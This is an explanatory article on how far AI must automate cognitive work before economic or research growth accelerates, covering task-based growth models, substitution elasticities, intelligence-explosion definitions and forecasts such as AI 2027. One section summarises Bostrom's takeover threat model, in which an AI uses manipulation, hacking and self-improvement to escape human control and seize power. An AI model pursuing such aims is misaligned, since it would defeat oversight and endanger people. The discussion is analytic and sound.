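# Which cognitive tasks AI must automate for rapid economic or research growth

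## What does it mean for growth to depend on automating certain tasks?

Forecasts that artificial intelligence (AI) will make economies grow many times faster than today usually assume AI that can do all the work people do. Some economists and AI researchers think a narrower set of abilities would be enough, such as writing code, choosing which experiments to run, or doing any job that needs only a computer. Judging these claims requires a model of how output depends on individual tasks and what changes when machines take over some of them. Economists have used such a model since the 1990s, and they meant it to cover steam engines and looms as well as software.

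### Production as a list of tasks

In the task view, an economy produces things by completing many tasks, such as debugging a program, driving a lorry or setting up an experiment. A person or a machine can do each task, and automation is the switch from the person to the machine. Zeira (1998), in *Workers, Machines, and Economic Growth*, built a growth model around inventions that let a producer use less labour but require more machinery. In his model, only countries with high productivity adopt such inventions, because a machine pays for itself only where wages are high enough. So a task can be automatable long before anyone automates it.

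In 2017 Aghion, Jones and Jones, in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, boiled Zeira's model down to a few lines and applied it to AI. A unit of labour does one unit of any task that people still do, and a unit of capital (machines, computers) does one unit of any automated task. In the simplest version total output is

Y = A · K^α · L^(1−α)

where K is capital, L is labour, A is the level of technology and α is the combined weight of the automated tasks. If A improves at rate g, output per person grows in the long run at g/(1−α). The division by 1−α appears because machines are themselves output: a richer economy builds more of them, and they raise output again. Suppose technology improves by 1.2% a year. With 40% of the tasks automated (by weight), output per person grows 2% a year, and with 70% automated it grows 4%.

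This prediction doesn't match history. Machines have taken over one task after another since the Industrial Revolution, yet in the United States both the growth rate and capital's share of income stayed roughly stable for most of the twentieth century. In the simple model, tasks keep their full share of spending however cheap they become. Aghion and colleagues instead assume that more of one task makes up only poorly for less of another (an elasticity of substitution below 1). Spending then shifts from tasks that machines have made cheap to tasks that people still do. Agriculture's share of the economy, for example, shrank towards zero as farming became vastly more productive. Under this assumption, essential tasks that improve slowly, which economists call bottlenecks or weak links, limit overall growth.

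Jones and Tonetti (2026) point out in *Past Automation and Future A.I.* that a firm automates a task when a machine has just become as cheap as the worker, so the switch itself gains nothing. The gain comes afterwards, because the task then improves as fast as machines do. They estimate that in the American industries they studied, machines got better at their tasks at least 3 percentage points a year faster than people did at theirs. At that pace, and with wages and machine prices unchanged, a machine that matches the worker in the year of the switch does 1.8 times as much as the worker for the same money 20 years later.

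Jones and Tonetti also calculate that about 87% of productivity growth up to 2023 would not have happened if American businesses had stopped automating new tasks in 1950 but kept improving the machines they already used. The figure deserves some caution because the draft is preliminary and they dated the automation of tasks by querying a ChatGPT research tool, a step they call "heroic". But the mechanism doesn't depend on the exact number. When machines improve only at a fixed set of tasks, the tasks outside that set limit growth.

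### A level gain and a growth gain

"AI will raise output" can refer to a level gain or a growth gain. Suppose an economy produces 100 units this year and grows 2% a year. With a level gain, AI might raise output by 20% once, after which growth returns to 2%. With a growth gain, AI might add nothing at the start but raise growth from 2% to 4% a year for 20 years.

| | Now | After 10 years | After 20 years |
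|---|---|---|---|
| No AI, 2% growth | 100 | 122 | 149 |
| 20% more output once, then 2% growth | 120 | 146 | 178 |
| 4% growth for 20 years | 100 | 148 | 219 |

The faster-growing economy overtakes the other in the tenth year, and by the twentieth it produces 23% more. The gap would keep widening as long as growth stayed at 4%.

In practice, a one-time 20% gain in output is hard to tell apart from a lasting rise in growth early on, because new technology spreads gradually. If the gain arrived evenly over ten years, an economy that otherwise grew 2% a year would grow about 3.9% a year during that decade. That is nearly the same as a lasting rise to 4%. The difference would show only in the eleventh year, when growth would either stay up or fall back to 2%.

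### Why research gets special treatment

Most growth economists think lasting growth comes from ideas. A tractor helps the farmer who drives it, and a second tractor helps that farmer much less. A better design can improve every tractor, and one factory can use it without limiting another's use. Machines and workers therefore run into diminishing returns in a way that designs, recipes and algorithms do not, and an economy that stopped finding new ideas would eventually stop getting richer per person.

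Ideas get harder to find. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, cite evidence from industries as different as agriculture and semiconductors that steady progress has needed ever more research effort. Aghion and colleagues discuss two explanations. Researchers may make the easy discoveries first, or each generation may have to learn more than the last before it can contribute. AI might well relieve the burden of learning, since it can take in far more existing knowledge than a person can, but that would not make the remaining discoveries any easier.

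Charles Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, notes that US growth has stayed at roughly 2% a year for 150 years, through electrification, antibiotics, semiconductors and the internet. Many of those inventions also automated parts of research, as Jones observes in a passage that appears in Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026), yet the long-run growth rate did not change. In a slide presentation, Jones (2025) likens this to the Red Queen's race, in which one runs faster and faster to stay in place. In the gloomier of his two scenarios, the great inventions kept growth from slowing, and AI is the next invention to keep it at 2% for a while.

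The case for expecting more from AI is that researchers have so far been people, whose number grows slowly. If AI systems could do research, the research workforce could grow as fast as anyone can build and run computers, and some of its discoveries would make the AI researchers themselves better or cheaper to run. Whether that would more than offset the rising difficulty of finding ideas depends on the returns to research effort, meaning how much more research output each doubling of effort brings.

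Automating only some research tasks has a weaker effect than automating all of them. In the model of Aghion and colleagues, if research tasks are hard to substitute for one another and ideas get harder to find, automating a batch of tasks and then stopping raises the level of output but not its long-run growth rate, because human researchers remain scarce. Raising the growth rate requires continued automation, so that the same number of people can concentrate on a shrinking set of tasks.

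### Explosive growth, self-sustaining acceleration and intelligence explosion

Growth of 4% a year would be a historic change for a rich country, but writers on AI use "explosive growth" to mean something much faster, about ten times today's rate. *Explosive Growth from AI Automation* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) defines it as a year in which world output exceeds 130% of its highest level in any earlier year, so a mere rebound from a disaster doesn't count. At 30% a year, the world economy doubles in a little over two and a half years.

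A one-time increase in the level of output can also meet this definition if it happens quickly enough. AI that doubled world output within two years would push growth above 40% a year for those two years. The same doubling spread over two decades would add about 3.5 percentage points a year, leaving growth well below the threshold in every year.

Explosive growth refers to the economy. Other terms describe progress in AI itself, and people use the best known, "recursive self-improvement", in conflicting ways. Two of the economists on the Cunningham paper explain in a note for METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, that some writers apply it to any feedback loop in which AI helps build better AI. Others reserve it for fully autonomous improvement, or for feedback strong enough to make growth faster than exponential. Cunningham and colleagues therefore define narrower terms.

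*R&D automatability* is what people usually mean by fully automated research. It means that AI can make technological improvements on its own that are at least as good as those of human researchers, at equal cost. Companies might still employ human researchers because of regulation or slow adoption.

*Self-sustaining acceleration* means that AI can make AI progress speed up without any growth in outside inputs such as human researchers or computing hardware. Suppose an index of the efficiency of AI algorithms stands at 100 and rises by 50 points a year, a growth rate of 50%. Later it reaches 200, with the same number of researchers and the same chips. If it then rises by 75 points a year, growth has slowed to 37.5%. A rise of 100 points would keep growth at 50%. A rise of 150 points would increase growth to 75%, which would be self-sustaining acceleration.

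An *intelligence explosion*, in their usage, is a mathematical extreme: AI capabilities go to infinity in finite time.

None of these guarantees the next, though it is easy to slide between them. The statistician I. J. Good did so in 1965, when he argued that once a machine could design better machines "there would then unquestionably be an intelligence explosion". AI could do every research job and the index might still rise by only 75 points, because the remaining ideas were harder to find or because experiments needed chips that nobody had added. Progress could also, in principle, feed on itself while people still did part of the work, since the definition of self-sustaining acceleration holds the number of human researchers fixed but does not require it to be zero. And an acceleration can end long before progress becomes infinite. Cunningham and colleagues give the example of low-level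 code that runs at 50% of the hardware's possible efficiency, which AI can make twice as fast but no faster. They estimate, very roughly, that present feedback is too weak for a self-sustaining acceleration, though it seems to be getting stronger.

Faster AI progress need not reach the wider economy. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish the narrow abilities that improve algorithms from the broad ones that make AI useful in other work, and show that progress in the narrow abilities could accelerate while economic output did not. Aghion and colleagues similarly argue that if physical tasks are essential, even unlimited intelligence may raise output only modestly unless it also finds ways to make those tasks much more productive.

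### The full-automation baseline

The models are much less ambiguous about AI that can replace people at every task. Erdil and Besiroglu find that standard growth models consistently predict explosive growth once AI can effectively substitute for human labour. Today an economy can use part of its output to build more machines but not more workers, and the shortage of workers limits the value of extra machines. Once AI does the work, the economy can build more workers too. These AI workers produce more ideas and more output, part of which can be used to build more of them.

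In a model by Erdil and Besiroglu, investment in AI workers can produce explosive growth even without technological progress. They assume that the human brain does about 10^15 calculations a second and that AI software could match it with the same amount of computation, which puts an AI worker at around $15,000 at the hardware prices of the time. Growth then passes 30% a year if the economy saves about a fifth of its output, an ordinary saving rate for a rich country. If the brain does ten times as many calculations, explosive growth looks unlikely at those prices, though they expect hardware to keep getting cheaper. The calculation also leaves out the cost of robots, which is a large omission for a claim about *every* task.

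They put the chance of widespread automation followed by explosive growth this century at about even, and warn that their forecast applies the models well beyond the conditions in which anyone has tested them. Regulation could slow AI down, and energy or land could run short. But most of the dispute among growth economists is about what happens when automation is incomplete.

Researchers disagree sharply about how many tasks must be automated before growth accelerates. Jones argues that growth won't speed up much until the vast majority of the weak links, the tasks that limit overall output, are automated, which would delay the large gains. Jones and Tonetti reach a similar view from their historical estimates. By contrast, a 2026 model by Davidson and co-authors finds that growth can run away despite bottlenecks if automation advances fast enough, according to the summary in *Bridging Distant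 Ideas* (2026). Erdil and Besiroglu say their finding covers AI that replaces people in "a majority or all" tasks, but an economy with a majority of its tasks automated may be very far from one with all of them automated. How many tasks can remain unautomated before the prediction of rapid growth fails, and is the answer the same for AI research as for the economy as a whole?

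## Which limited sets of abilities have been proposed as enough?

Proposals for a shorter list of abilities go back at least to 1965. They differ in both the abilities they name and the results they predict. Some predict runaway progress in AI research, one predicts an AI that takes control of the world, and others predict very fast science or economic growth. A list that is enough for one of these results could easily be too short for another.

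### Designing better machines

Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". But his argument for an intelligence explosion relies on only one of those activities, the design of machines, so skill at machine design alone would seem to be enough to cause one.

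In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Ord (2026) spells out a step that Good left implicit. The first AI must build a second that is better at AI research, the second must build a third, and so on. Even then an explosion isn't certain, and Ord allows for cases in which the gains quickly fizzle out. Suppose an AI scores 100 on some scale of design ability, its first redesign adds 10 points, and every later redesign adds half as much as the one before. Each machine is a better designer than its predecessor, but none ever reaches 120.

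In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) make the current, more careful version of the claim. They argue that automating AI research and development could compress years of AI progress into months or less. They call this an intelligence explosion, a much weaker use of the term than the mathematical one. They expand "machine design" into a whole line of work: writing code, preparing data, inventing algorithms, running experiments and managing the research. They think AI may well take over this work before most other work, because nearly all of it happens on computers, success is often easy to measure, and AI companies know their own work best. They acknowledge that nobody has data on which of these tasks will stay hard to automate, or how much those tasks would slow the rest.

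### Skills that can produce other skills

In *Superintelligence* (2014) the philosopher Nick Bostrom lists six "superpowers" that would matter to an AI trying to take control of the world. *Superintelligence 8*, a reading-group guide to the book, summarises them:

- intelligence amplification, for improving its own intelligence
- strategizing, for reaching distant goals and overcoming opposition
- social manipulation, for winning support and escaping human control
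- hacking, for stealing computers and money
- technology research, for creating weapons, surveillance or space transport
- economic productivity, for earning money to spend on the rest

An AI has one of these superpowers only if its abilities in that area substantially exceed those of the rest of the world combined.

An AI doesn't need all six superpowers at the start. For example, one that is very good at AI research could use that skill to give itself social skills. In Bostrom's scenario, researchers build an AI that becomes more and more helpful in improving itself. Once it contributes more to its own improvement than the researchers do, it may develop whichever superpowers it still lacks.

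Intelligence amplification looks like the most important of the six, but readers in the discussion of *Superintelligence 8* point out that it may not be the only starting point. An AI with extraordinary social skills could persuade human researchers to improve it, and one that was good at hacking or business could get the money to pay them. These indirect routes are less suitable if the aim is speed, because an AI that hires people to do its research has to wait for them.

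Bostrom also describes a case that requires much less ability. An AI with no rivals, enough patience and enough care about catastrophic risks might need strength in only a few narrow areas to eventually take over much of the reachable universe. But this process has no deadline, so it is weak evidence about what rapid growth requires.

### The work behind science and technology

In *Forecasting Transformative AI, Part 1* (2021), Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, proposed focusing on AI that can automate all the human activities needed to speed up scientific and technological progress. He called this a Process for Automating Scientific and Technological Advancement, or PASTA. He chose this target to avoid arguments about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do everything people can. PASTA could be a collection of systems. Some might write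 papers or design manufacturing processes, others might judge the results, and "manager" systems might divide up the work.

A Process for Automating Scientific and Technological Advancement (PASTA) could leave people every job that science and technology don't need. The predicted result is explosive progress in research, because PASTA systems could copy themselves and find cheaper ways to make more copies. They would not have to be cleverer than people, only as good as people at making more PASTA systems.

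Karnofsky soon conceded that this is a demanding requirement. In *Weak point in "most important century"*, he wrote that AI that automates 99% of the work might have far less effect than AI that automates all of it, because it might be able to propose experiments but not run them, or run them but not get regulatory approval. People could keep a few tasks at most. But he suggested that the automation might only need to cover a small part of the economy, such as the development of ever more efficient computers, solar panels, mining and manufacturing robots, and space probes. Together these could produce explosive growth in energy, materials and computing power. He says he hasn't worked out how AI would automate each activity.

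### From superhuman coder to superintelligence

The most exact definitions come from *AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025. One of its supporting documents, *Takeoff Forecast* (Kokotajlo and Lifland, 2025), defines four milestones and gives a speed-up for each. A speed-up of 5 means that one week of work on AI software with AI's help achieves as much as five weeks without it, assuming computing power doesn't increase much in either case.

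| Milestone | Definition | Speed-up | Time to the next milestone if only people did the research |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder | Does the coding tasks in AI research 30 times faster than the company's best coder. With 5% of its computing budget, the company can run 30 such agents for each human researcher | 5 | 15% chance of no time at all, otherwise about 4 years |
| Superhuman AI researcher | Does the whole job of the best human AI researcher, with the same 30-fold advantages in speed and numbers | 25 | About 19 years |
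| Superintelligent AI researcher | Is vastly better than the best human researcher, with a lead twice as large as the best researcher's lead over the company's median one | 250 | About 95 years |
| Artificial superintelligence | Is much better than the best human professional at every cognitive task | 2,000 | |

The third definition measures the lead in doublings. If the best researcher's work is worth 4 times the median researcher's (two doublings), a superintelligent AI researcher's work is worth 16 times the best researcher's (four doublings).

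At the superhuman coder stage, AI agents write and run the code, while people still choose the experiments, set priorities and interpret the results. This limited set of abilities leads to the later ones by speeding up research. Four years of human research would take almost ten months if sped up 5 times, and about two months if sped up 25 times. In the forecasters' simulation, the speed-up rises along the way, and the median time from superhuman coder to superhuman AI researcher is about four months. If the superhuman coder arrives in March 2027, the median date for superintelligence is April 2028.

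The forecasters' 80% interval for superintelligence runs from June 2027 to beyond 2100. They later added a warning that the forecast relies heavily on intuitive judgment. Whether coding alone could deliver even the five-fold speed-up is also disputed. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) presents their replacement model, which predicts the full automation of coding about three to five years later than the old one did, largely because it predicts that AI will speed up research less before that point.

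### A share of all cognitive work

Davidson (2023), in *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*, measures AI by the share of cognitive tasks it could take over and doesn't specify particular skills. He counts any part of a job as cognitive if someone could in principle do it remotely or if the human brain does it. This includes nearly all office work and the thinking in physical jobs, such as a plumber making sense of what is under the sink. He weights each task by its economic value in 2020. World output was then roughly $100 trillion, of which about half went to workers, so automating 20% of that work would be worth around $10 trillion a year.

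AI reaches the 20% mark when it could "readily" automate that share of tasks. This means that using it would be profitable, organisations could make the necessary changes within a year if they prioritised them, and there is enough computing power to replace everyone doing the tasks.

Davidson claims that AI would reach 100% of cognitive tasks soon after reaching 20%, with a median gap of about three years. The simulations give a 10% chance that the gap is less than ten months and a 10% chance that it is more than twelve years. He doesn't claim that 20% is enough for explosive growth. He chose 20% somewhat arbitrarily as a starting point, because a single success such as self-driving cars might account for 5%, and at 50% AI might already be transforming the world.

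The gap depends on how much harder the remaining tasks are. Davidson's best guess is that training AI to do every cognitive task needs 10,000 times as much "effective compute" (computing power multiplied by the quality of the algorithms) as training it to do 20% of them, though he finds anything from 10 times to 100 million times plausible. In his best-guess simulation, closing this gap takes about 12 years with human effort alone. It takes about 5 years when AI also speeds up software research, chip research and the wider economy as it takes over more tasks, even though people still do most of the work at the start. The three-year median comes from varying the assumptions, including the possibility that AI research is easier to automate than other work. If it is much easier, AI will have taken over most AI research tasks before it can do a fifth of cognitive work in general.

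Davidson would expect superintelligence less than a year after AI could do all cognitive tasks. But the model leaves out shortages of training data and delays in putting AI to use.

Another common proposal is AI that can do all remote work, meaning any job that needs only a computer and an internet connection. Programmers, accountants and most theorists would be replaceable, while nurses, builders and laboratory technicians would keep the physical parts of their jobs. This proposal covers a little less than Davidson's because it excludes the thinking that people do on the spot in physical jobs.

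Some people expect the physical work to follow anyway. Inference Magazine's *How much economic growth from AI should we expect, how soon?* describes the prevailing view in San Francisco, which is that an AI researcher will be built, millions of copies of it will produce a superintelligence, and the superintelligence will work out how to build robots that can do everything else. The magazine is sceptical about the pace. Its growth model, in which workers hand more and more cognitive tasks to AI agents, adds 3 to 9 percentage points to annual economic growth, probably towards the lower end. Even the top of that range would bring an economy growing 2% a year to only 11%, well short of the 30% that counts as explosive. The estimate doesn't quite test the remote-work claim, though, because it covers only the near future and assumes that people still manage the agents.

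### The proposals side by side

| Proposal | What AI must be able to do | What people may still do | Predicted result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good | Design better machines than people can | Everything except machine design | An intelligence explosion |
| Bostrom | Exceed the rest of the world in one key skill, above all improving its own intelligence | Many other tasks, until the AI acquires the missing skills | An AI able to take control of the world |
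| Karnofsky (PASTA) | Do all the human work needed to advance science and technology | Jobs that research doesn't need | Explosive scientific and technological progress |
| Davidson, 20% | Do a fifth of cognitive tasks by economic value | The other four-fifths and physical work | AI that can do all cognitive tasks about 3 years later |
| Davidson, 100% | Do every cognitive task | Physical work | Superintelligence in less than a year |
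| Kokotajlo and Lifland, superhuman coder | Do all the coding in AI research | Choosing and interpreting experiments | AI software progress 5 times faster |
| Kokotajlo and Lifland, superhuman AI researcher | Do the whole job of the best AI researcher | Work outside AI research | AI software progress 25 times faster |
| All remote work | Do any job that needs only a computer | Physical work | Explosive economic growth, in the strongest version |
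| Chan and colleagues | Do most or all AI research and development | Work outside AI research | Possibly years of AI progress in months |

Only two of these rows, PASTA and remote work, contain a direct prediction about science in general or the economy. The others predict only more capable AI. Chan and colleagues note that even superhuman AI might not speed up technological progress much, because experiments, supply chains and regulatory approval all take time.

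### Lists that are longer than they look

The definition of a "superhuman coder" is broader than the name suggests, because it includes every coding task in AI research, even those that would otherwise hold up the rest. Suppose an AI did most of the coding instantly but was no faster than a person at finding faults in very large programs. If that took up 5% of the coders' time, coding as a whole could go at most 20 times faster, short of the 30-fold requirement. Programmers call this limit Amdahl's law. Because the requirement is an average, the AI can be no faster than a person at a few tasks, but only if they took up no more than about 3% of the original time.

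Some of the coding tasks also require abilities that few people would call coding. *Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025), another *AI 2027* document, lists the gaps between passing a good test of AI research engineering and being a superhuman coder. The system must complete projects that take people about a month and work in codebases of up to half a million lines. It must also keep several connected projects going and start from a vague description of what the project should deliver, without ready-made tests to check its work. A person who could do all that would be a senior engineer with considerable planning ability. Lifland and Jurkovic also expect the first such system to have research judgment at least as good as the median AI company researcher's, although the definition doesn't require it.

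The next milestone, a superhuman AI researcher, is broader still. In the discussion of the essay *AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law*, one of the forecasters explains that the milestones should cover everything researchers and engineers at AI companies do to make AI better at AI research. One participant takes this to mean that a superhuman AI researcher must beat people at "basically everything except vision", an interpretation that startled another. That may go too far, because a researcher can improve an AI's fiction without being a good novelist, so skill at AI research doesn't require skill in every subject. But a system that could learn whatever its research required could probably learn many other jobs too.

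PASTA has a similar problem. Reading papers and proposing hypotheses are cognitive tasks, but many experiments need someone to handle cells, chemicals or machinery. Karnofsky's shorter list of computers, solar panels, robots and probes covers a small part of the economy, but making them requires a wide range of abilities, including those used in mining, refining, precision manufacturing and construction.

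### Is there a single key skill?

The economist Robin Hanson rejects the idea that one skill could unlock all the others. He debated this on a blog in 2008 with Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which later published the exchange as a book. The debate opens with an imaginary company named UberTool, which claims its tools are so good at improving one another that it can develop them in private and then take over one industry after another. Hanson thinks investors should be very doubtful. In his view, most progress comes from many small improvements by many people in many areas, and a company working alone would miss nearly all of them.

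Hanson's real-life example is Douglas Engelbart, whose laboratory developed the computer mouse and early forms of hypertext and shared documents in the 1960s. Engelbart deliberately built tools that would make his team better at building tools. The ideas eventually spread through the whole economy, but his team never gained a large lead over everyone else. Hanson expects AI to develop in much the same way, because he regards "intelligence" as a name for many separate abilities, each of which needs its own improvements.

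Yudkowsky replied that a computer mouse doesn't change the brain of the engineer who uses it. Most of the design work still happened in human heads, so better tools sped up only a small part of it. An AI that improved its own thinking would be changing the designer, and it would think better about every subject, including how to improve itself further. He also argued that human brains are only three or four times the size of chimpanzee brains, and evolution had relatively little time to change their design, yet humans came to excel at everything from farming to spaceflight. On this account, a few changes to a general ability can matter more than any number of changes to specialized ones.

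Bostrom makes a similar argument from human evolution. *Superintelligence 8* reports an objection from the computer scientist Ernest Davis, who points out that brains grew far more before humans appeared than afterwards, yet the earlier growth brought no comparable gain in power. A reader in the same discussion suggests that humans succeeded because they became better at storing and passing on knowledge. If so, the decisive change was in communication, and human evolution is much weaker evidence for the importance of general intelligence than Yudkowsky and Bostrom think. Both sides rely on very few cases. Human evolution happened once, and Engelbart's failure to pull ahead may show only that his tools were too weak.

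Later writers accept much of Hanson's premise but not his conclusion. Eric Drexler's *Reframing Superintelligence*, a 2019 report from the Future of Humanity Institute, describes many separate AI services that automate the tasks of AI research. Together they could keep improving AI technology without any single system improving itself. Karnofsky and Davidson also allow for collections of narrower systems. None of these proposals requires a master skill, but all of them require something to cover every essential task. A fully automated AI company would still depend on chip makers and power suppliers, and automating its own research would not by itself speed up their factories.

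## How much does output rise when only some tasks are automated?

Most of the proposed lists would leave people doing a large part of the economy's work. If AI became extremely good at the listed tasks and no better at the rest, the rise in output would depend mainly on how much the economy spends on the listed tasks and how easily they can substitute for the others (the elasticity of substitution, σ). Modest changes in σ can determine whether the gain is barely noticeable or transforms the economy.

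### Why a low σ makes every task essential

The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how much buyers shift toward a task when it becomes cheaper relative to another. If σ is 1, halving a task's relative price doubles its relative use, so the task keeps its share of spending. If σ is 0.5, halving the relative price raises relative use by only about 41%, so spending on the task falls by about 29% relative to spending on the other.

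The usual formula with this property is the production function with constant elasticity of substitution (CES). For two kinds of task it is

Y = (a₁ · Y₁^ρ + a₂ · Y₂^ρ)^(1/ρ), with ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

where Y is total output, Y₁ and Y₂ are the amounts of each kind of task that the economy completes, and a₁ and a₂ are weights that add up to 1. At σ = 0.5 the exponent ρ is −1, and the formula simplifies to

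1/Y = a₁/Y₁ + a₂/Y₂

Suppose thinking has a weight of one third, all other work has a weight of two thirds, and the economy does 100 units of each. Then 1/Y = 1/300 + 2/300, so output (Y) is 100. Doubling the thinking changes the sum to 1/600 + 2/300, and output rises to 120. More thinking can only shrink the first term towards zero, which would leave 1/Y = 2/300, so output can never exceed 150.

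| Thinking (other work stays at 100) | Output if σ = 0.3 | Output if σ = 0.5 | Output if σ = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 200 | 114 | 120 | 124 |
| 1,000 | 119 | 143 | 180 |
| 100,000 | 119 | 150 | 292 |
| Unlimited | 119 | 150 | 338 |

Every value of σ below 1 produces such a ceiling, because ρ is then negative and a very large amount of one task adds almost nothing to the sum. A negative ρ also makes every task essential, because if the economy stops doing one, that task's term becomes infinite and output falls to zero. If σ is 1 or more, unlimited thinking would bring unlimited output.

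When σ is low, the economy needs less extra thinking to get close to its ceiling. At σ = 0.3, a tenfold increase in thinking brings nearly the whole possible gain, so it hardly matters whether AI is ten times or a million times better than people. At σ = 0.75, even a thousandfold increase leaves a good deal more to gain.

### Infinitely good software and infinitely good thinking

The same formula gives the gain from making any set of tasks infinitely productive. In a competitive economy, a task's share of spending equals its share of the sum inside the brackets. If tasks with a combined share s become infinitely productive, their terms vanish and the sum shrinks to 1 − s of its former size. Raising that to the power 1/ρ gives

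new output / old output = (1/(1 − s))^(σ/(1 − σ))

In the March 2026 version of their paper, Jones and Tonetti apply this to software, which makes up about 2% of American GDP, and to cognitive labour, meaning anything a remote worker could do with a computer. They put cognitive labour at one third of GDP, because about two thirds of GDP goes to workers and they assume that half of this pays for cognitive work. They also consider an economy in which machines are infinitely good at 95% of all tasks and people do the rest.

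| σ | Software (2% of GDP) | Cognitive labour (one third) | 95% of all tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | Output × 1.009 | × 1.19 | × 3.6 |
| 0.5 | × 1.02 | × 1.5 | × 20 |
| 0.75 | × 1.06 | × 3.38 | × 8,000 |

Infinitely good thinking would raise output by 19% at σ = 0.3 (Jones and Tonetti report 18%), by 50% at σ = 0.5 and by 238% at σ = 0.75. In a talk in May 2026, Jones said that "we'd be just 2% richer with infinite software". That is true at σ = 0.5, but at σ = 0.3, the value he and Tonetti had adopted by then, the gain is less than 1%.

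Computing offers a precedent for the surprisingly small software figure. Jones points out that a desktop computer has 100 million times as many transistors as people had access to in the 1970s, but people have not become 100 million times as productive. They still have to do the tasks that computers don't, such as deciding which matrix to invert before a computer inverts it very quickly.

There is more reason to doubt the 2%, which Jones and Tonetti support with the output of the publishing industry, including software companies. Programmers who work for a bank or a car maker are counted in those industries instead, so the share of GDP that pays for writing software could be larger. If it were 4%, the gain at σ = 0.5 would be about 4%. Even that would be weak support for the claim that automating coding would cause explosive economic growth, at least through its direct effect.

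Infinitely good thinking would raise annual growth more if it arrived quickly. MBI Deep Dives' *The Slow Singularity* quotes an earlier draft in which Jones and Tonetti observed that a 50% gain spread over a decade would add around 5 percentage points a year to growth (4.1 with compounding). At σ = 0.75, a gain of 238% spread over five years would lift an economy's annual growth from 2% to about 30%, the threshold for explosive growth. Growth would stay at that rate for the five years and then drop back.

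### Moving the displaced workers

Jones and Tonetti's cases hold everything outside the automated tasks fixed, so the displaced workers stay idle. If AI took over the work of accountants and programmers, many of them would look for other jobs, and the tasks that limit output would gain workers.

An appendix to the paper gives a formula for this effect in the simplest case, where everyone is equally good at every task. In an economy that uses only labour, with workers spread evenly across tasks, automating a third of the tasks with infinite productivity raises output by 19% at σ = 0.3 if the displaced workers do nothing. If they instead spread out over the remaining tasks, each of those tasks has 1.5 times as many workers as before, which multiplies output by a further 1.5 and brings the total gain to 78%.

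In a real economy, machines do some of the remaining tasks, and moving workers between jobs doesn't add machines. Suppose that cognitive labour, other labour and machines each receive a third of GDP, as Jones and Tonetti's shares imply. Moving all the cognitive workers into other work then doubles the labour available for it, and at σ = 0.3 output rises by 48%.

The number of machines needn't stay fixed for long either, since a richer economy can buy more. If investment eventually restored the old ratio of machines to output, the gain in output at σ = 0.3 would reach 169%.

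| After cognitive labour becomes infinitely productive | σ = 0.3 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Displaced workers idle, no extra machines | 19% | 50% | 238% |
| Displaced workers move to other tasks, no extra machines | 48% | 100% | 368% |
| Displaced workers move and machines increase in line with output | 169% | 300% | 1,500% |

The bottom row is optimistic, because it assumes that any programmer could become an electrician or nurse and leaves out the years needed to build new factories. But the top row, the one Jones and Tonetti print, is much too pessimistic as a forecast of the effect of infinitely good thinking.

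Some of the movement can happen inside a single job. In 2016 the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton said that hospitals should stop training radiologists, because AI would soon read scans better than they could. There are now more radiologists than in 2016, and they earn more. Jones explains this by noting that radiologists do more than read scans, so automating part of the job can make the rest more valuable.

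All of these gains are one-time increases in the level of output. If the 169% gain arrived evenly over 20 years, it would raise annual growth by about 5 percentage points for those 20 years only. Annual growth would exceed 30% only if the gain arrived within about four years, which would leave little time to retrain electricians or build factories.

### How low is σ?

Jones and Tonetti have no direct measurement of σ between tasks, so they infer it from studies of how easily businesses replace workers with machines. In the task model, businesses do this partly by making more use of the tasks that machines already perform and partly by giving machines new tasks. Because σ leaves out the new tasks, an estimate that includes them should be higher than σ, so Jones and Tonetti treat the published estimates as upper limits.

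Jones and Tonetti cite three such estimates. A 2022 literature survey by Gechert and colleagues argues for an average of 0.3, Oberfield and Raval (2021) find values between 0.5 and 0.7, and Young (2025) finds about 0.4 to 0.5. All are below 1, which supports the idea of weak links. But they help much less in choosing between 0.3 and 0.5, and the gain from infinitely good thinking is 19% at 0.3 and 50% at 0.5.

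Changes between versions of the paper illustrate the difficulty. In January 2026 Jones and Tonetti used 0.5, a common choice in research on tasks, and described it as the typical median in literature surveys. In March they used 0.3, citing much the same studies. By July the blogger Bayesian Investor was discussing a version that used 0.2. At that value, infinitely good thinking would raise output by only 11%.

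Jones and Tonetti also use as evidence the share of income that goes to the owners of computers. It rose from about 3.7% to 4.3% of the private business sector's output in the late 1990s and has since fallen to 3.0%, even though the amount of computing power has grown enormously. With σ above 1, cheaper computing should have pushed the share up. A σ below 1 predicts the fall and can also fit the earlier rise, because in this model the share goes up when computers take on new tasks fast enough.

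Both kinds of evidence describe averages over past tasks, and the formula assumes that σ is the same for every pair of tasks. But the effect of automating cognitive tasks depends on how well computer work can make up for a shortage of physical work, such as building and nursing. A better-designed building might need fewer hours of bricklaying, but it would still need bricks. A value of 0.2 or 0.7 for the σ between these two kinds of work would not be very surprising.

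### What automation has contributed since 1950

Jones and Tonetti also used the model to work out how much past growth came from automation. They measure growth by total factor productivity, the part of output growth that extra workers and machines don't explain. Total factor productivity growth averaged 1.2% a year in American private business from 1950 to 2023.

The calculation begins with an estimate of the share of tasks that machines did at each date. Jones and Tonetti used ChatGPT for this step because they judged that searching the literature on each industry was too big a job for research assistants. They had it list essential tasks that people could in principle perform and that already existed decades ago, such as assembling an engine or managing a factory, and then estimate how far businesses had automated each task at roughly ten-year intervals. By this measure, machines did about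 33% of private business tasks in 1950, 55% in 1975, 72% in 2000 and 81% in 2023. On average, machines took over 1.7% of the remaining human tasks each year.

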